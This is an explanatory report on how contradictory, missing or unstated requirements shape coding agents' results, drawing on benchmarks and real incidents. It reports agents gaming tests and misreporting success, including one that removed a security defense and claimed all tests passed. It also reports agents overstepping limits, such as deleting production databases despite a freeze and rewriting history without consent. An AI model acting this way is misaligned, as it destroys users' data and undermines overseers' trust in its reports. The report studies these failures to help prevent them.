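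Some of the altered descriptions don't contain a contradiction. One task was originally to swap the case of each letter. In the altered version, lowercase letters should become uppercase and uppercase letters should stay as they are. This is a consistent request for a different program, so any model that fulfills it fails the original tests.

Under this scoring, a model that asks which requirement applies also fails. It passes only if it guesses that the older requirement should prevail and then writes correct code. If q is the share of programs that follow the original requirement, and p is the pass rate with clear wording, the expected pass rate is roughly

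Pass@1 ≈ q × p

For GPT-4 on HumanEval, q is 6.7 / 73.8, or about 9%. On MBPP it is 8.4 / 38.6, or about 22%. These are rough estimates, because a contradiction may also cause ordinary coding errors. They suggest that GPT-4 usually let the added text change the program. That may have been reasonable, since a careful programmer with nobody to ask might have done the same.

The kind of text that GPT-4 added may also explain why HumanEval scores fell further. In the paper's examples, the HumanEval contradictions often change the input or output type, so almost no program that obeys them can pass the tests. The MBPP contradictions more often add a final clause, such as "but return one item only", which a model can ignore.

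The comparison between defects is therefore uneven. After an omission, the model's default may happen to pass the tests. An ambiguous sentence still allows the intended meaning, while an inserted contradiction conflicts with it. The experiment shows that one conflicting sentence can reliably make the model fail a task it would otherwise have gotten right. It doesn't show that contradictions are the worst defect in practice, because that also depends on how often people write them, and they seem to be rare in recorded sessions.

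Contradictions also did more harm than ambiguity on the newer models that Richter and Papadakis tested.

Scoring can also go wrong for purely technical reasons. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a cleaned-up benchmark for coding agents, reports that the old scoring program could not install its hidden tests when an agent had edited one of the same data files. Two models had lost 44 runs this way, and the repair eliminated all of those losses.

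### When the tests contradict the written task

In most projects the agent can read the tests, and they can conflict with the rest of the task specification. Biyani and Dvijotham (2026), in *SpecGuard*, define such a conflict precisely. A task with description D and tests T is conflicted if

¬∃f such that Spec_D(f) ∧ Test_T(f)

Requirements are contradictory when no program can both behave as the description requires and pass the tests. In one example, the description calls for four-digit years with leading zeros, so that year 1 becomes "0001", while a test expects "001".

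In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) deliberately made tests conflict with the written task. In some tasks they changed one expected value in the tests. In others they added a test that contradicted an existing one. They told the agents to follow the written task, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. An agent could pass only by violating the written task, either by changing the tests or by writing code that treated the tested cases specially.

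GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks that had one changed value. On LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming puzzles, it passed 2.9%. The researchers had stated which source had priority, so these passes are failures to follow instructions as well as effects of a contradiction. In an ordinary project, the priority may be unstated, and an agent that fits its code to a wrong test may believe it is doing its job.

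On LiveCodeBench tasks whose tests contradicted each other, GPT-5 passed 92% with a loosely worded prompt and 1% with the strictest one, which told it to stop and explain any flawed test. Letting agents end the run with a short message calling for a human also lowered GPT-5's pass rate on the corresponding SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9%, and that of OpenAI's o3 from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

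More recent models still do this. Biyani and Dvijotham report a rate of 81% for GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE-bench tasks with altered tests. In one run, the task required the agent to keep a defense against session fixation, an attack in which someone takes over a user's login by planting a known session identifier. An altered test could not pass with that defense in place. The agent removed the defense and reported that all tests passed.

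In 51 of the 349 tasks (15%), the altered test didn't contradict the description, because it concerned behavior that the description never mentioned. For example, one description was about stacking matrices, while the altered test expected a wrong result from multiplying them. An agent that satisfies such a test breaks the program without violating the written task.

Conflicts also arise by accident. Biyani and Dvijotham searched Python projects on GitHub for reports of wrong tests from the first nine months of 2026 and confirmed 22 conflicts. *Rebuild Dossier* (2026) describes two cases in which an agent rebuilding an existing app copied a measurement error. The reference tests had recorded an on-screen value at the wrong moment, and the agent implemented that wrong value. Two cases can't show how common this is, but they show that an agent may treat whatever a test records as a requirement.

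In all these experiments, the description is taken to be right and the test wrong. In a real project, the reverse can be true. If a test fails because the deletion removed records less than seven years old, that test may be the only part of the project that still reflects the law. If so, an agent that changes the test to match the manager's request would remove the project's only check against illegal deletion.

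### Which instruction prevails

The manager's request and the retention rule come from different places, and vendors publish rules for resolving such conflicts. The AGENTS.md specification, as quoted by Augment Code, gives priority to the file closest to the code the agent is editing, but an explicit request in the chat overrides every file. In OpenAI's Codex, according to *AGENTS.md Advanced Patterns* (2026), the harness joins the files from the top of the project down to the current directory, and the last one takes priority.

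OpenCode, by contrast, combines all its instruction sources, and its documentation warns that "ordering is not an override mechanism". Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, loads only one type of project file per session and ignores the rest. Claude Code by default reads AGENTS.md only if it finds no instruction file of its own. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) points out that if a developer adds a private CLAUDE.local.md to a project that relies on AGENTS.md, the agent stops reading AGENTS.md without any notice. The retention rule then disappears from the specification, and the contradiction becomes an omission that the agent can't detect.

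A published rule also doesn't guarantee what the model will do. *OctoBench* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes 32 tasks for coding agents, each with one pair of conflicting instructions and no stated priority between them. The instructions came from the user's request, the project's instruction file or the system prompt (the text the agent's developer places ahead of everything else). The averages below cover eight models.

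| Conflict | Source followed more often | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request and project file | Request | 82.4% | 66.7% to 95.7% |
| System prompt and project file | System prompt | 76.3% | 61.1% to 94.4% |
| Request and system prompt | Neither | Request 50.4% | 39.6% to 64.0% |

The models date from 2025, and each type of conflict had only about a dozen tasks, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But every model favored both other sources over the project file. That is what people want for most conventions, because a developer who asks for tabs today probably means it. With the retention rule, though, a model would probably follow the manager's instruction, which is the wrong outcome because she has no authority to waive the rule and may not know it exists.

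Moving the rule to the system prompt would help only with some models. Developers train many models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which system messages outrank user messages and user messages outrank tool output. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, tested how well this works in 14 open-weight models by sending the same instructions in different places and orders. When a policy at the start of the system or developer message conflicted with later instructions, OpenAI's gpt-oss models usually followed the policy, while every Qwen model tested usually followed the later instructions.

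Order mattered even within one message. When two conflicting lines shared a message, the models obeyed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that obeyed either one. When the lines were in separate messages, that share fell to between 23% and 63%. By contrast, a study by He and colleagues found that models given two conflicting constraints in a single prompt were more likely to satisfy the later one. The two studies used different models and tasks, so both results may be right. Developers therefore can't rely on putting the important rule first or last to ensure that a model follows it.

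The developer also can't count on the model to report the conflict. Laddha and colleagues searched the replies for phrases that mention or hedge a conflict and found them in at most 2.92% of replies. Numbering the instructions by priority didn't solve the problem. Even with only two priority levels, the evidence ruled out 95% compliance for each model.

Removing the contradiction is safer than relying on precedence. Often one rule just lacks an exception. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026) describes a project whose instructions required the program to close every object of a certain kind after use, but never to close one particular object of that kind. Reviewers noticed the conflict and limited the first rule to the other objects. The retention rule could likewise specify which records it covers and require agents to block logins instead of deleting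 those records.

Some conflicts have no such middle ground, and somebody has to delete one of the instructions. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) describes a file that told agents to put new components in one directory and, under the next heading, in another. An automatic search flagged 28 files or passages like this, and the researchers confirmed 16 of them by hand.

### When the instruction file contradicts the code

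Zhu and colleagues measured how strongly a written rule overrides existing code. This effect is useful when the rule is current but harmful when it is out of date.

*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) tested outdated rules in 40 small Python projects. In each project, the instruction file required one convention and the working code consistently used another, such as printing messages to the screen instead of writing them to a log. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol each added a feature without being told whether to follow the file or the code. They followed the file in 90.1% of their choices.

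Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex mentioned it in only two of 80. In 20 runs, Codex rewrote existing code to match the file, and the project's own tests then failed in 17 of them. Reporting a contradiction is therefore not enough if the agent has already followed the wrong requirement.

Xu and Wu then added one sentence to the user's personal instruction file, instructing the agents to follow the existing code when it disagrees with the documentation and to list every inconsistency in the final reply. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, no agent rewrote working code, and all tests passed. Xu and Wu attribute the original behavior to the instruction hierarchy, because the model receives the file as an instruction but the code only as tool output. The reversal fits that explanation but doesn't prove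 it, since a direct statement of priority might work whatever the cause.

The sentence is also right only when the file is the outdated source, as it was in all 40 projects. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) examined architecture rules in real instruction files and found that the code already broke almost one in five when they were written. Usually the offending code was older than the rule. One rule prohibited importing a certain library in business code, which already imported it in 107 places. The team may have written the rule to stop this practice, and an agent that gives priority to existing code would add another import. Asking for a list of every inconsistency is useful in either case, because the team can then decide whether to correct the file or the code.

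## Unstated limits on actions and unstated security requirements

Most omissions from a task's requirements lead to a failed test or a few hours of repairs. Omitting a limit on what the agent may access or change, or a requirement that the program resist attacks, can do much more harm. An agent can delete the wrong database or write a program that is easy to break into and still finish the task and pass every test.

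### Why people leave limits out

The manager who asked the agent to remove inactive users didn't name the database, and didn't say whether the agent may deploy the cleanup script or rent a cloud server to test it. Ji and colleagues describe such limits with a model from NIST, the US standards agency, for deciding whether to allow a request to a computer system. The decision depends on who is asking, which action they want, which object it affects and the environment. An agent acts for the user who started it, but the request can leave the action, object or environment unspecified.

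People are used to passwords and office habits enforcing limits on actions, and they can't list every action that a request doesn't permit. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Overeager Coding Agents* that users rarely list what is off-limits, so the agent has to infer it. Even developers who write standing rules for agents mostly have other concerns. In *From Correctness to Collaboration*, Shi (2026) sorted 91 sets of such rules into four expectations: follow standards and processes, ensure code quality, solve problems effectively, and collaborate with the developer. Limits on access may appear among the standards, but they aren't a separate category.

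A capable agent reaches an unstated limit sooner because it can get past obstacles. If a password fails, an ordinary script stops with an error, but an agent can look for another password or a different tool. The same is true of an agent that rarely stops. Ji and colleagues ran five combinations of harness and model on operations tasks, and the one with DeepSeek-v4 acted in 83.0% of runs, far more than any other. It had the highest rate of safe successes (36.8%) but also the highest rates of acting on the wrong object (31.8%) and acting too broadly (44.4%), although it overstepped no more often per action than the others.

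### Measuring the effect of a missing limit

Qu and colleagues call an action overeager if the user hasn't authorized it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changes something or reads sensitive data. In one of their scenarios, the user asks the agent to tidy a directory of five files. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 deleted the two trash files, but also two project files and `.env.old`, the only copy of the production system's passwords.

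The researchers wrote two versions of the prompt for each of 76 scenarios, which differed only in whether they included a block of text stating the scope of the user's consent. The table shows the share of runs with at least one overeager action.

| Model in Claude Code | Scope stated | Scope not stated |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

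The size of the effect is uncertain. When the researchers repeated the MiniMax runs without the stated scope, they got 6.6% instead of 21.1%. In a larger set of 500 scenarios, where other features of the prompt and files also varied, the difference for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6.

The harness made a larger difference. On the 500 scenarios, Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but 1.1% in OpenHands, an open-source harness that asks before continuing. Asking first didn't seem to reduce task completion much, since OpenHands completed 74.8% of tasks and Claude Code 69.9%, though the OpenHands figures exclude runs that timed out. The benchmark's agents run with their permission checks disabled, so the 27.7% rate doesn't apply to Claude Code with approvals switched on.

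Ji and colleagues varied the request in finer steps, writing 32 versions of each of 69 operations tasks. The versions differed in how explicitly they stated the intended action, the target object or the reach of the operation. The files, tools and correct action stayed the same. The table covers only runs in which the agent acted. Each cell compares the most explicit or contained wording with the vaguest or most far-reaching.

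| What varied in the request | Safe success | Wrong object | Too broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended action | 50.9% → 29.4% | 31.9% → 50.4% | 47.3% → 66.3% |
| Target object | 67.9% → 8.6% | 9.6% → 75.1% | 31.4% → 87.0% |
| Contained or shared system | 42.4% → 43.0% | 37.3% → 37.6% | 54.9% → 54.3% |

An unclear target did by far the most harm, while agents could often work out a vaguely worded action if the request named one object. The last row is more worrying, because wording that placed the operation on a shared or production system made almost no difference. Agents were also barely less likely to act at all, at 64.0% of runs compared with 65.5%. They didn't behave as if mentioning that a database is in production implied a limit, though a user may think it does. The models were fairly small, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, and ran without approval of individual commands, so stronger models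 or supervised agents may do better.

How often agents acted too broadly also varied with the kind of system. They did so in 14.4% of runs on issue tracking and similar work, 59.8% on deployment and traffic control, and 77.2% on infrastructure and monitoring, though the last figure comes from very few tasks and is only a rough indication. A mistake in a shared routing or alerting system affects more than the object the user named.

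### Three production databases

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations and payments. On April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database, as founder Jer Crane recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Crane doesn't quote the request and calls it only "a routine task" in the staging environment. The agent found that its credentials didn't match and tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the cloud provider Railway. It used an access token from an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it could also delete storage.

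The deletion took nine seconds and also destroyed the recent backups, because Railway stored them in the same volume. When Crane asked for an explanation, the model replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model generates such an explanation afterwards, so it isn't a record of what led to the action. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* advises caution about the story for this reason. Crane first restored a three-month-old backup and rebuilt recent bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. The Verge reports that the company eventually recovered the data.

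On February 26, the engineer Alexey Grigorev lost the platform behind DataTalks.Club, which held two and a half years of students' coursework. He describes the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, published under the name alexeyondata. He was using Claude Code with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources. Grigorev had left Terraform's state file, which lists the resources it manages, on his old computer. Without that file, Terraform had no record of the existing resources and began to create duplicates.

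Grigorev stopped it and told the agent to find out which resources were new and which belonged to production, so that it would delete only the new ones. He then copied over an archive from the old computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison. When the agent unpacked the archive, the old state file, which listed the production system, replaced the current one. The agent struggled to delete the duplicates individually, then said that `terraform destroy` would be "cleaner and simpler", since Terraform had created the resources. Grigorev found this logical and let it run. The command deleted everything in the state file, including the database and its snapshots. Amazon's support staff found a hidden snapshot and restored it after 24 hours. One of the restored tables had 1,943,200 rows.

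The Replit incident of July 2025 is different because the user had stated a limit. Jason Lemkin, who runs the software community SaaStr, had been building an app with Replit's agent for nine days when the agent deleted his live database. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, and Fortune (2025) reports that a "code and action freeze" was in force. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) adds that Lemkin had told the agent not to change code without permission. According to SFist (2025), the agent also had a directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". None of these accounts suggests that the freeze could be read as allowing a deletion. The agent claimed that recovery was impossible, but Lemkin got his data back, according to the blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*.

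| Incident | Gap in the specification | Instruction the agent broke | Access that allowed the loss | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | No explicit rule about deleting storage or using tokens found elsewhere | A general rule against guessing | A token for web domains could delete production storage | Access rights |
| DataTalks.Club | Possibly no ban on deleting resources as a group | The limit to duplicates, if Grigorev stated it | The agent could destroy a production system that had no deletion protection | Access rights and the agent's own mistake |
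| Replit | None that explains the deletion | The freeze, and the duty to show changes first | The agent could change the live database during the freeze | Instruction-following |

The PocketOS case comes closest to a requirement defect. One rule that the agent later quoted forbids "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asks for them. Git tracks versions of code, so the rule's wording did not cover deleting a storage volume, which the agent did with a different tool. A careful reader would still have understood the rule's purpose, and nobody had asked for a deletion.

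The DataTalks.Club case depended on a fact that was missing from the new computer. Fortune (2026) attributes the loss to a small setup mistake that caused the automation to misidentify what was safe to delete. But the agent had the old state file by the time of the deletion, and checking it would have shown the production database. The agent had earlier advised Grigorev to keep the new project separate from that system, but he refused in order to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

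Clearer wording alone would probably not have prevented any of these losses. The three incidents show how the damage builds up when an agent has broad access and nobody has separated the backups from the data. Three incidents that became news are not enough to estimate how often this happens.

### Security that nobody asked for

A feature request usually describes what ordinary users should be able to do, but security requirements cover what the program must do when someone deliberately sends it unusual input. For example, a function that imports documents from an archive can work for every customer and still let an attacker write files outside the intended directory.

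*BaxBench*, by Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025), was an early test of whether models supply such protection. It has 392 tasks, each to build the server side of a web application. The researchers tested whether each program worked and then attacked it with expert-written exploits. The exploits succeeded against about half of the working programs.

Later benchmarks use real code that contained vulnerabilities. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 tasks in large Python projects. For each task, the researchers took the version of a project from just before developers fixed a vulnerability, removed the affected feature and had an agent write a request for it. Hidden tests check whether the new code works, and separate tests check whether it has the original vulnerability.

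SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet produced working features for 57.0% of the tasks, the most of any agent, but solved only 11.8% of the tasks securely. In one task, it wrote a function for the web framework Django that compares a typed password with the stored one. The function returned immediately if the stored password was unusable, while the secure version performs a slow dummy calculation first. An attacker could learn which usernames exist by timing the replies.

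Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) extended this method to seven languages in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*. They removed the code around each of 150 vulnerabilities and asked six agents to write it again from a description that didn't mention security. Each vulnerability became three tasks: filling in a function, rewriting a file and rebuilding a larger part of the project. Between 73.6% and 91.3% of the results worked, but the best model, Claude Fable 5, produced working, secure code on only 25.1% of tasks.

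In one task, Kimi-K3 rebuilt a function that imports data in YAML, a common text format. It chose a standard YAML reader that lets the uploaded file specify which Java objects to create, which an attacker can exploit. The code passed all 14 functional tests but failed all four security tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the safe version of the same reader and passed all the tests.

Every task in these benchmarks is one that human developers had already gotten wrong, and Wu and colleagues favored vulnerabilities whose fixes touched many files and lines, so the results don't show that three quarters of all agent-written code is insecure. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports a far smaller gap on 48 other tasks. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 wrote working code in 94.2% of attempts and code that was both working and secure in 86.7%.

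The missing requirement does not explain every failure. Wu and colleagues' experts examined 120 failed runs and found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including the vulnerability. The missing requirement better explains Kimi-K3's failures, because that model usually built only what the description spelled out. It sometimes wrote a security test, failed it, and dismissed the test as too strict.

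Coding agents can also miss unstated requirements for speed and reliability, though security is the best measured of the unstated requirements. Many of Qwen3.8-Max's failures in the same audit were deadlocks, where parts of a program wait for each other forever, or calculations that became very slow on large inputs.

### What happens when somebody asks for security

The simplest remedy is to add the missing requirement. The table shows the effect of doing so in three of the studies. In each cell, the first figure is the share of results that worked and the second is the share that also passed the security tests.

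| Study and model | Added text | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, Claude 4 Sonnet | The exact type of weakness to avoid | 57.0% / 11.8% | 55.4% / 15.1% |
| Wu and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol | One general sentence | 89.1% / 24.7% | 87.6% / 46.2% |
| Wu and colleagues, GLM-5.3 | One general sentence | 87.1% / 21.3% | 87.6% / 38.2% |
| Wu and colleagues, Qwen3.8-Max | One general sentence | 89.3% / 22.0% | 91.8% / 37.6% |
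| Wu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | One general sentence | 73.6% / 18.0% | 70.4% / 19.1% |
| *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, Sonnet 5.5 | A general request for security | 94.2% / 86.7% | 88.8% / 87.9% |

Zhao and colleagues' agents scored low in the "before" condition even though it already included a general reminder about security. Naming the weakness raised the score by 3.3 percentage points, or about six tasks. Asking the agent to identify the likely weaknesses itself had a similar effect on security but reduced the share of working code by seven points.

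For three of the four newer models that Wu and colleagues tested, a one-sentence security reminder helped much more and barely affected function. These models could evidently apply defenses that they left out unless asked. *SecureVibe* (2026) reports that, among GPT-5.6 Sol's working solutions, the secure ones more often came from runs in which the agent had planned, coded and tested for the specific risk. This is a correlation, but it suggests that a reminder helps when it leads the agent to do this work.

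The reminder helped least on tasks where the programmer needs to know the owner's policy. Without it, the six models secured 34.3% of tasks about memory errors, where the defense is a check next to the code that needs it. They secured 2.4% of tasks about server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes the server contact an address that it shouldn't, and 0.7% (one of 144 attempts) of tasks about information exposure, where the program must withhold certain data. With the reminder, three models reached about 50% on memory errors, while the two policy-dependent types still had some of the lowest rates.

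Adding "make it secure" therefore leaves some requirements as incomplete as before. We can expect a competent programmer to check the length of an input without being told. But if the manager's new customer page must not show customers' payment history to support staff, somebody has to write that down, because a page that showed it could also be correct.

Concrete, testable requirements seem to work better. Ong and Vikati (2026) gave agents requirements such as rejecting an uploaded program file or refusing ordinary users access to the administrator's list. Amplifying, which published the study, reports that in six sessions per agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 passed 84.7% of the tests of stated requirements and Codex with GPT-5.4 passed 83.3%. The tasks were simpler than those of Wu and colleagues, so the two studies' figures aren't directly comparable.

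Detailed security requirements can also reduce the number of working programs an agent produces. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) added such requirements to tasks from BaxBench. With FastAPI, a Python framework, the share of an agent's working programs that withstood every exploit rose from 70% to 83%, but the number of these secure working programs fell from 16 to 15. The percentages imply that the total number of working programs fell from 23 to 18. The same happened with another framework, Flask, where the number of secure working programs fell from 18 to 16. Differences this small could easily be chance, but they show how the security rate among working programs can rise without giving the user more usable programs.

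### Technical limits instead of better wording

Crane instead concludes from his loss that instructions to a model are only advice and that the systems the agent uses should enforce the limits. He argues that a token should work only for particular operations in a particular environment, that a destructive operation should need a confirmation the agent can't give itself, and that backups should be stored where the same command can't reach them. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* likewise begins with the decision to give the agent production-level access.

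The incidents largely support him. A token limited to web domains would have prevented the PocketOS deletion regardless of what the agent inferred. At Replit, the instruction was already in place and didn't stop the agent, so repeating it more forcefully would have done little to help. Grigorev now keeps backups outside Terraform, tests every night that he can restore one, and has turned on deletion protection. He also runs Terraform commands himself after reviewing the plan.

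Even a low failure rate adds up over many tasks. In Qu and colleagues' paired scenarios, Sonnet 4.6 still overstepped in 3.9% of runs when the prompt stated the scope. At that rate, the chance of at least one overstep in 20 tasks is 1 − 0.961²⁰, or about 55%. Those scenarios contain deliberate temptations, and most oversteps are not disastrous. But stating the scope in the prompt is too little protection when a single overstep could end a business.

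Technical limits can also be incomplete, because the people who specify them forget the same things they forget in a request. Crane couldn't have restricted a power he didn't know the token had. Limits can also fail to work as intended. Crane describes a case from December 2025 in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and Cursor's agent ran more commands anyway. A Cursor employee blamed a bug in the enforcement of Plan Mode, the setting that is supposed to keep the agent from making changes. Grigorev had assumed his automatic snapshots would survive, but the command that deleted the database deleted them too.

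Backups also can't undo every kind of harm. The car rental companies had customers at the counter on Saturday morning and no record of their bookings. If an agent writes a page that exposes private data, restoring a backup doesn't make the data private again. Restricting the agent's access gives little protection, because the finished program exposes the data later, using the access it needs to serve customers. Better specifications and security tests therefore matter more for unstated security requirements than they did in the three deletions.

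Ji and colleagues recommend both kinds of remedy. They describe naming the exact target as the easiest measure available to users, and their results on unclear targets support that. For high-risk operations, they propose that the operating system intercept the command and either block it or require confirmation from outside the agent.

The manager needs access rights to rule out the worst outcomes and wording to guide the agent within what remains. Her request could say: "Work only on the staging copy. Block logins, delete nothing, and use no credentials except the ones in this project's settings file." An engineer could then give the agent a new database account with only these rights:

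`GRANT SELECT, UPDATE (can_log_in) ON users TO cleanup_agent;`

With this account, the agent can read the user table and change whether each user may log in, but it can't delete rows. If it blocks the wrong people, somebody can reverse the change in minutes. It may still lock out customers who connect through their own programs, because access rights don't define which users count as "inactive".

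## How much failure in real work comes from the specification

Experiments that insert a defect into a request can show its effects, but not how often such defects cause failures in real work. In the largest study of real sessions, Tang and colleagues attributed 15.36% of the problems they found to an underspecified instruction and 36.49% to an agent that failed to follow a clear one. These results don't support the view that agents misbehave mostly because they faithfully carry out flawed instructions.

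### What developers objected to

Their 20,574 sessions come from two public collections of chat histories and date from September 2024 to April 2026. Some developers worked in a code editor such as Cursor, and others used command-line agents such as Claude Code. GPT-5.4 read each session and recorded episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to its work, producing 29,896 records. A second pass kept 16,118 and discarded the rest, mostly because the quoted messages didn't support them. Two researchers checked 200 of the remaining records and judged 93% to be genuine.

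GPT-5.4 then assigned each episode one cause, or two if both clearly contributed. The percentages add up to more than 100 because 6% of episodes have two causes.

| Cause | What happened | All | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following failure | The agent broke a clear instruction | 36.49% | 29.96% | 48.50% |
| Cannot determine | The log doesn't show the cause | 26.85% | 28.97% | 22.94% |
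| Underspecified instruction | The agent filled a gap in the request wrongly | 15.36% | 17.65% | 11.15% |
| Premature action | The agent acted before learning enough about the project | 11.11% | 11.94% | 9.58% |
| Scope overreach | The agent knowingly did more than the developer asked | 9.47% | 10.65% | 7.29% |
| Context loss | The agent contradicted something settled earlier | 4.30% | 4.37% | 4.18% |
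| Default-driven override | A habit of the model prevailed over a stated preference | 2.44% | 2.63% | 2.10% |

The label "underspecified instruction" also covers ambiguous and contradictory requests. Contradictory requests originally had their own label, but it applied to only about 18 of the 16,118 episodes (0.11%), so the researchers merged it into this one. Some contradictions may be hidden under other labels. For example, if a request conflicts with the project's instruction file and the agent obeys the file, the episode looks like a failure to follow instructions because the chat log usually doesn't contain the file.

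When a flawed request did cause trouble, the developer usually complained that the agent had misread it. Complaints of misreading make up 26.95% of all episodes, and the researchers attribute 44.10% of these complaints to an underspecified instruction. Complaints with that cause make up about 12% of all episodes and roughly three quarters of the episodes labeled as underspecified.

Complaints about broken constraints were more common, at 38.33% of episodes, and 73.68% of these had instruction-following failure as a cause. In one case, a developer wanted a minimal change to let one database column hold empty values, and the agent expanded it into a full migration procedure. Between February 2025 and April 2026, episodes per user message fell, but broken constraints made up a growing share of episodes.

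### How certain the causes are

GPT-5.4 used the label "instruction-following failure" only when an agent broke a clear instruction and the log showed no more specific reason, such as lost context. The label therefore does little to explain why the agent broke the instruction.

Excluding the undetermined episodes raises the share of underspecified instructions to 15.36 / 73.15, or 21%. If every undetermined episode came from a flawed request, the share would be 42%. That upper limit is unrealistic, because the undetermined episodes are concentrated among complaints about faulty code and false reports of success, where the log records that something failed but not what the agent saw in the project.

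The labels are also unreliable. On a sample of 100 episodes, GPT-5.4 chose the same causes as the researchers' final labels 72% of the time, with a confidence interval of 63% to 80%. It agreed with another model, Claude Opus 4.8, 60% of the time. Partial matches counted as disagreements, so these figures somewhat understate the agreement. Still, even a low error rate can inflate the share of a less common label. If GPT-5.4 had wrongly blamed the request in one in twenty of the other episodes, those errors would account for about four of the 15.36 percentage points. Such errors probably couldn't reverse the gap between 15% and 36%, but neither figure is precise.

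### The episodes that did lasting damage

In 90.50% of episodes, the only loss was effort or trust, and another 8.44% involved damage that was easy to undo. Of the 11 episodes with damage that was hard to reverse, five affected systems outside the project, four affected the wider project, one affected only the code the agent was working on, and one affected the developer's environment.

According to Tang and colleagues, in most of the 11 cases an agent crossed an explicit limit on its authority. One agent finalized a release without confirmation. Another rewrote the project's version history and deleted work the developer hadn't yet committed. These agents were not faithfully carrying out flawed instructions.

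One of the 11 is harder to classify. A developer wanted help setting up passwordless logins. The agent changed the Terraform configuration, which recreated the user account store and destroyed the existing users' data. It then made changes that would have deleted the store again. The researchers label this an instruction-following failure, yet they write that the agent "should have inferred" the constraint once the data loss became visible. On that account, the first deletion violated a constraint that nobody had stated. A requirements engineer could call this an omission, though any careful reader would have known the developer wanted to keep the accounts.

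The count of 11 is uncertain because GPT-5.4's severity labels matched the researchers' in only 64% of the sampled episodes. Claude Opus 4.8 independently analyzed 500 of the sessions and classified fewer than 2% of episodes as hard to reverse, which still allows for a rate many times higher than 0.07%.

### Missed requirements in SWE-RPG

The specification seems to play a much larger role in benchmark failures. In *SWE-RPG*, Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026) traced failures on 163 tasks from 31 Python and Java projects to the stage where the agent first went wrong. They kept each task's original request, and GPT-5.4 compared it with the developers' discussion, their finished code and the tests to list the important points the request left implicit. The lists averaged 4.5 points per task, and two of the researchers reviewed them all.

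Three agents (Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode) attempted every task twice with each of six models, for a total of 5,868 runs. They solved the task in 31.5% of runs. For each failed run, GPT-5.6 Sol compared the agent's steps with the list of implicit requirements and a reference plan to identify the stage where the run failed. Its choice matched the human consensus in 46 of 50 sampled failures.

| Stage at which the run first went wrong | Share of all runs, by combination of agent and model |
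|---|---|
| Understanding the requirements | 24.5% to 46.0% |
| Planning the change | 5.5% to 17.8% |
| Writing the code | 7.4% to 37.4% |

Requirement and planning failures together account for 46.7% of all runs, or about 68% of the failed ones. The method favors this result, because a run that misses a requirement and also contains a coding error counts only as a requirement failure.

A missed requirement also doesn't always mean that the request was defective. In one task, OpenRefine, a data-cleaning tool, removed spaces from tab-separated files even when the user had turned that setting off. The task's list of implicit requirements includes keeping the handling of comma-separated files unchanged. But the request mentioned only tab-separated files, so a careful reader would have left the others alone. Other requirements on the lists concern naming and code structure, which an agent can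 often learn from the project.

The shares can differ considerably even when the model and the written tasks are the same. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 40.5% of the tasks in Codex and 39.3% in Claude Code, but missed requirements explained 26.4% of the Codex runs and 40.5% of the Claude Code runs. Coding errors explained 23.9% and 7.4%, respectively. These differences must come from the harness, chance or how GPT-5.6 Sol interpreted the logs.

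The logs may omit some of what the agents got right. OpenCode solved slightly more tasks than the other two agents, yet GPT-5.6 Sol found evidence in OpenCode's logs for only 43.8% of the expected edit locations, compared with 79.7% for Claude Code. An agent can seldom fix a bug without finding the right place in the code, so OpenCode probably made many correct decisions that left little trace in its logs. Agents could also have understood requirements that they never mentioned.

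*From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) checked the claims that agents make. Depending on the model, between 4.8% and 8.1% of their claims about the task's requirements were wrong, compared with at least 10.2% for every other type of claim. In two thirds of the errors about requirements, the agent understood a requirement but applied it to too many or too few cases. Agents may therefore understand the written request fairly well and still miss what it leaves out. The error rates would not include those misses, because an agent makes no claims about a requirement it never considers.

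### An older category with a misleading name

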